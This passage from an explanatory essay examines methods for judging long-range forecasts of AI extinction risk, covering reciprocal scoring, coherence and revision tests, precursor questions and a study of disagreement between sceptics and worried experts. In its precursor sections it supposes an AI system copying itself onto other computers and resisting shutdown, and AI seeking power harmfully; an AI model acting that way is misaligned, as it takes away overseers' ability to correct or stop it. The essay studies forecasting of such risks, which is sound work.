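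Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three have settled on one of these, none can gain by changing her answer alone. To rule out the lazy answers, the forecasters must know that at least one of them will do the work and expect everyone who does it to reach the same conclusion. The prize must also be worth the effort.

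That last condition is doubtful for AI, since even the members of Samotsvety disagreed widely about the chance of a takeover.

Forecasters may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs, and Karger and colleagues suggest a precaution against each:

| Reason to misreport | Precaution |
|---|---|
| She expects the other team to be biased, so she copies the bias | Recruit people known for accuracy on many subjects |
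| She knows something the other team may not know, so she ignores it | Use large teams that share what they find |
| She would rather guess than do the work | Require visible contributions and reward good explanations |
| She has a friend on the other team | Keep membership secret, or use more than two teams |

The precaution about private knowledge works only for facts that are fairly easy to find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that they all miss it is 61%. A difficult technical argument about AI could easily be that hard to find, and a forecaster who understood it would then do better to leave it out.

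Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions whose outcomes would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and Covid cases in India. They randomly assigned them to three groups, which differed in who could win a $100 prize.

| Group | Who won the prizes | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
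|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Ordinary scoring | The five closest to the real outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | The five closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |

The errors are standardised so that the control group's average is zero. The ordinary and reciprocal scoring groups both did better than the control group, and the small difference between them could easily be luck (p = 0.40). On another measure, which also covered how well people judged their own uncertainty, the reciprocal group scored −0.51, slightly worse than the ordinary group's −0.61.

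This is good evidence that people will work on a question even if its outcome won't affect their score, which supports the premise that an extinction estimate can come from the same process as a forecaster's record. It is weaker evidence that the estimate will be accurate. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes, so the people trying to match them were matching forecasters who had a reason to be right. In a tournament about extinction, participants would be trying to match another team that had no outcome to aim at either.

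The second study in the paper is closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US Covid deaths under various policies. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecast without any new policy was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. There were almost 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The forecasters had given roughly a one in four chance to a 2020 total that high, so it wasn't a terrible miss. Still, their combined forecast of deaths was much too low, even though the two teams had agreed closely about the policies.

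In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

A simple model from the same paper shows why the method can't correct a shared error. A forecaster chooses her forecast *f* to make this as large as possible:

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *m*)²

Here θ is the truth, *m* is the average forecast of the others, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her best choice is a weighted average of her own estimate of θ and her guess at *m*, with weights α/(α + π) and π/(α + π). If she expects the others to have reached her conclusion, the two numbers match and she reports her own estimate. But if the same misleading evidence raises everyone's forecasts by ten percentage points, her forecast *f* rises with *m*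 and nobody loses any of the prize. Two teams that agree on 0.4% win the full prize even if the right answer is 12%, and the same holds with the numbers swapped.

In the model, a published median can also anchor later forecasts. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI extinction is public. Suppose a forecaster's own research leads her to 5%, but she expects the other team to say about 0.4%. If she gives her own estimate a weight of 0.2, she will report 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 1.32%. If the others reason the same way, the next median will be close to the last one even if most of them have changed their minds.

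Karger and colleagues recognise both problems in general terms. They write that the method works only if forecasters can't know the other team's views in advance and can't take lazy shortcuts. Their precautions would make it harder to copy a published number without doing any research, but a forecaster could still do the research and then move towards that number.

Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They call reciprocal scores a silver standard, meaning that we should trust them only if they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real events. They suggest asking for both direct and reciprocal forecasts on every long-range question and checking each year how well the reciprocal ones predict later forecasts and outcomes. This would show whether the method works on questions that eventually resolve, but trusting it on extinction would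 still require a further argument.

The XPT also tested how well participants could predict one another's views. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This might seem to favour the low estimates, especially as some evidence suggests that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate about the near future.

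However, the result could have a simpler cause. People often assume that others think as they do, and most XPT participants gave low estimates. If the median estimate is 1%, someone who believes 1% and expects everyone to agree predicts the median exactly, while someone who believes 20% and guesses a median of 10% is nine points off. The participants most convinced of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it. In a tournament where most people believed 20%, the same assumption would have given the sceptics the worse scores. So although the finding is a reason to doubt how well the worried participants understood their colleagues, it is only a weak reason to doubt their beliefs about AI.

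### Coherence

Anyone can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. The chance of extinction from all causes can't be lower than the chance of extinction from AI, and the chance of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2050. If a forecaster divides extinction into routes that don't overlap, their probabilities must add up to her total.

These rules apply to one person's forecasts, and some of them fail for a group's medians. In this made-up example, each forecaster's numbers add up but the medians don't:

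| | AI | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Forecaster C | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 6% |

Medians do preserve the rule about longer periods. If every forecaster gives 2100 at least as high a probability as 2050, the medians will be in the right order too. The AIRO models pass this check. Their medians for an AI catastrophe imply a risk of roughly 0.1% a year until 2030, 0.3% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.14% a year afterwards. These figures are coherent, but someone who expects AI to become steadily more dangerous would have reason to ask why the yearly risk falls by about half after 2050.

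People often fail such checks. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. On average, people attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes, but when people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Karger and colleagues warn that someone might similarly give war in the next three years a lower probability than war in one of those years, or war anywhere a lower probability than war in a particular region. The gap between the public's extinction estimates in odds and in percentages suggests an even more basic inconsistency, since 1% and one in 100 are the same number.

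A forecaster who estimates the risk from many routes to extinction separately may get a higher total than if she had estimated the risk of extinction as a whole. If she made both estimates and the totals did not match, she would know that something was wrong, but not which number to change.

Coherence tests are especially useful for AI forecasters because a developer can ask a language model thousands of related questions in separate sessions, whereas a person can remember her earlier answers and make the new ones fit. Daniel Paleka and colleagues grade models by how much money a trader could make from their contradictions. If a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win, the trader could sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues found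 that models with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. When other researchers trained a small language model to forecast events a few months ahead, its long-range forecasts also became much more consistent.

Consistency therefore seems to come partly from skill, at least when we compare models of very different ability. But a forecaster can be consistent without any skill. She could divide a coherent set of extinction estimates by ten and assign the remaining probability to survival, and the estimates would still be coherent. A simple program could also adjust contradictory numbers until they added up. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence that she thought about extinction as carefully as about the questions in her record. Failing it is more informative, because if she is consistent about elections but contradicts herself about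 extinction, her usual process has probably stopped working.

### Revisions

Forecasters revise their estimates as they learn more, and the revisions can reveal mistakes long before the outcome. If a forecaster says 10% today but expects to say 20% next year, she already has a reason to say 20%. She can still expect to change her mind, as long as the possible changes balance. For example, she might have a one-in-four chance of rising to 25% and a three-in-four chance of falling to 5%, so the estimate she expects to give, on average, is still 10%. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

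Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, describe a common mistake in which a forecaster who dislikes large changes compromises between her last forecast and what the evidence now supports. If the evidence justifies a rise from 10% to 20%, she might say 15% this month, 17.5% next month and 18.75% the month after, although nothing new has happened. Anyone who noticed this habit could predict her next forecast.

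Wilkinson and Ferro's test compares each forecast with the next one. It is easiest to follow when a forecast gives probabilities across a range of values, such as the year in which AI will pass some milestone.

1. Draw a random value from the later forecast, as if it were the outcome.
2. Find how much of the earlier forecast's probability lies below that value.
3. Repeat this for every pair of successive forecasts.
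4. Check whether the resulting numbers are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be if the forecaster is calibrated.

The test also works for yes-or-no questions. If the earlier forecast was 10%, "no" covers the lowest 90% of the scale and "yes" the highest 10%. If the later forecast is 20%, the tester draws "yes" with a 20% chance, then picks a random point in the drawn answer's part of the scale. A forecaster whose estimates regularly doubled like this would have 20% of her points in the top tenth of the scale, instead of the expected 10%.

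An older method checks only whether the revisions average zero and are uncorrelated. Wilkinson and Ferro describe a forecaster who always has the right central estimate but thinks the future is twice as uncertain as it is. Her central estimates pass the older check, but the new test can detect the error. The new test can miss some errors too. Wilkinson and Ferro construct three forecasts that pass when each is compared with the next and fail only when the first is compared with the third.

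The last step of the full test uses the outcome, but the tester can leave that step out. Forecasts that fail the remaining steps can't be calibrated for any outcome. A pass is much less informative, because these steps mainly measure whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that if good forecasts of one event were tested against the outcome of an unrelated one, only the final comparison would change, and the forecasts would probably still pass. By the same reasoning, good forecasts of rain on a certain day would pass if they were relabelled as forecasts of extinction.

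Someone who never updates can also pass. Her revisions are all zero, so they average zero and can't be used to predict a change. She passes the newer test that doesn't need the outcome too, because random values drawn from a forecast are spread evenly over an identical earlier forecast. Wilkinson and Ferro suggest a stricter version that requires forecasts to reflect information the forecaster had at the time. A tester could then check whether she changed her estimate after an AI system did something she had called very unlikely. Her failure to update would also eventually become clear as 2100 approached. If in December 2099 she still gave a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, she would be putting all the danger into the last month.

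The martingale property also limits how often a forecaster should make a large revision. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 0.4% has at most a one in 30 chance of ever reaching 12%, because otherwise her later estimates would average more than 0.4%. If a group of superforecasters moved from 0.4% to 12%, either something happened that they should have thought unlikely, or 0.4% was too low from the start. The same news might have moved them all, so their revisions would count as one surprise, not several.

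Forecasters can also change their estimates too much. Karger and colleagues suggest checking for this with a test from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squares of all her later revisions should add up to no more than *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For a starting probability of 12%, this limit is about 0.106. If she moves from 12% to 45% and back, the squares add up to about 0.218, roughly twice the limit. One such swing could be a reasonable response to unusual news, but a forecaster who often did this would be overreacting.

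Extinction creates a problem for all tests of revisions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining years. Each safe year should lower her estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. That decrease is balanced by a 0.3% chance each year that extinction happens and the right probability becomes 100%, but nobody would record that revision. Her estimate therefore falls predictably in every record that people can read, even if she is perfectly calibrated. A tester who didn't allow for this would wrongly conclude that she had been too pessimistic.

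Few people publish enough revisions of their extinction estimates for a good test, though an AI system could revise its estimate every day. A good result would support the premise that the forecaster responds to news about extinction as she does to news about the questions in her record.

### Precursor questions

An extinction estimate often depends on earlier events, and a forecaster can build a record by predicting those. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that by 2035 an AI system will copy itself onto other computers and resist being shut down. She gives a 5% chance of catastrophe if this happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Her overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.1% = 2.06%.

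| Chance of the precursor | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.06% |
| 80% | 5% | 0.1% | 4.02% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 20.06% |

A record on similar questions can test the 40%, but no record tests the 5%. Changing the 40% to 80% would only roughly double her total, while changing the 5% to 50% would raise it almost tenfold.

Waiting to see whether the precursor happens might not help much either. Suppose another forecaster also gives the precursor a 40% chance but thinks it would lead to catastrophe half the time. If it happens, both will have predicted it equally well, and the gap between their estimates of catastrophe will grow from 18 percentage points to 45. If it doesn't happen, both will put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, but they still won't know who was right about how dangerous the precursor would have been.

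Good forecasts on precursor questions directly support the premise that a forecaster's skill carries over from elections and prices to AI, but only for the part of the estimate those questions test. Someone could do well on them by extending trends in AI progress and still be guessing at the chance that a dangerous system would kill everyone.

A precursor should also be an event whose outcome would change the forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest arranging questions in a conditional tree, in which the answer to each question affects the probabilities of the next. In their example, the chance that world economic growth exceeds 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and 10% if it doesn't. In a contrasting tree that starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, the chance of such growth is 15% either way, so the baseball question doesn't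 help forecast growth.

One way to grade a question is to take the difference between forecasters' average risk estimates if the answer is yes and if it is no, then divide it by the typical spread among forecasters within each case. If the averages are 12% and 2%, and the spread is three points, the ratio is about 3.3. A high ratio shows that forecasters expect the answer to matter and broadly agree about how, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

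The Forecasting Research Institute later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions for such trees. Eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their probability of AI extinction by 2100. By this measure, the questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

Precursors can also help test arguments. Karger and colleagues propose giving a team credit when its explanations make another team's forecasts more accurate. If an explanation persuades people to raise a forecast from 30% to 50% and the event happens, their squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25. Someone whose arguments about AI often improved other people's forecasts would deserve to be listened to on extinction, even though nobody could score their arguments about extinction itself.

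### A study of disagreement about AI risk

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed so strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts, and the other 11 were experts who were worried about AI. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

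The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of that fall may have had little to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

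The institute asked participants to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics more, and a "no" would reassure the other group. For a typical pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

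Even this small change depends on the two people disagreeing about how likely a "yes" is. If both gave it the same probability, neither would expect their own estimate to change on average, so the expected gap would normally stay the same. The institute notes that if one question could settle most of the dispute, the participants would probably have disagreed less to begin with.

For at least half of the participants in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The institute gives examples of what a question this informative could do:

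| Participant's estimate | Chance of a "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical, 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

Even after the most reassuring answer, the worried participant's estimate would still be higher than the sceptic's after the most alarming one.

The groups hardly disagreed about whether very capable AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If we assume that a catastrophe would require AI of this kind, their medians imply that the chance of catastrophe by 2100, given that such AI arrives, is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group.

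The two groups also disagreed about how long AI would take to become dangerous. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, and the worried group expected this around 2045. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery.

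Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030. Many commonly debated topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy and its progress in many abilities, were poor tests of the disagreement. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI pursue the goals people intend. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have discovered something new, but if they are also waiting for one another, a group could keep the same estimate for years without anyone checking it.
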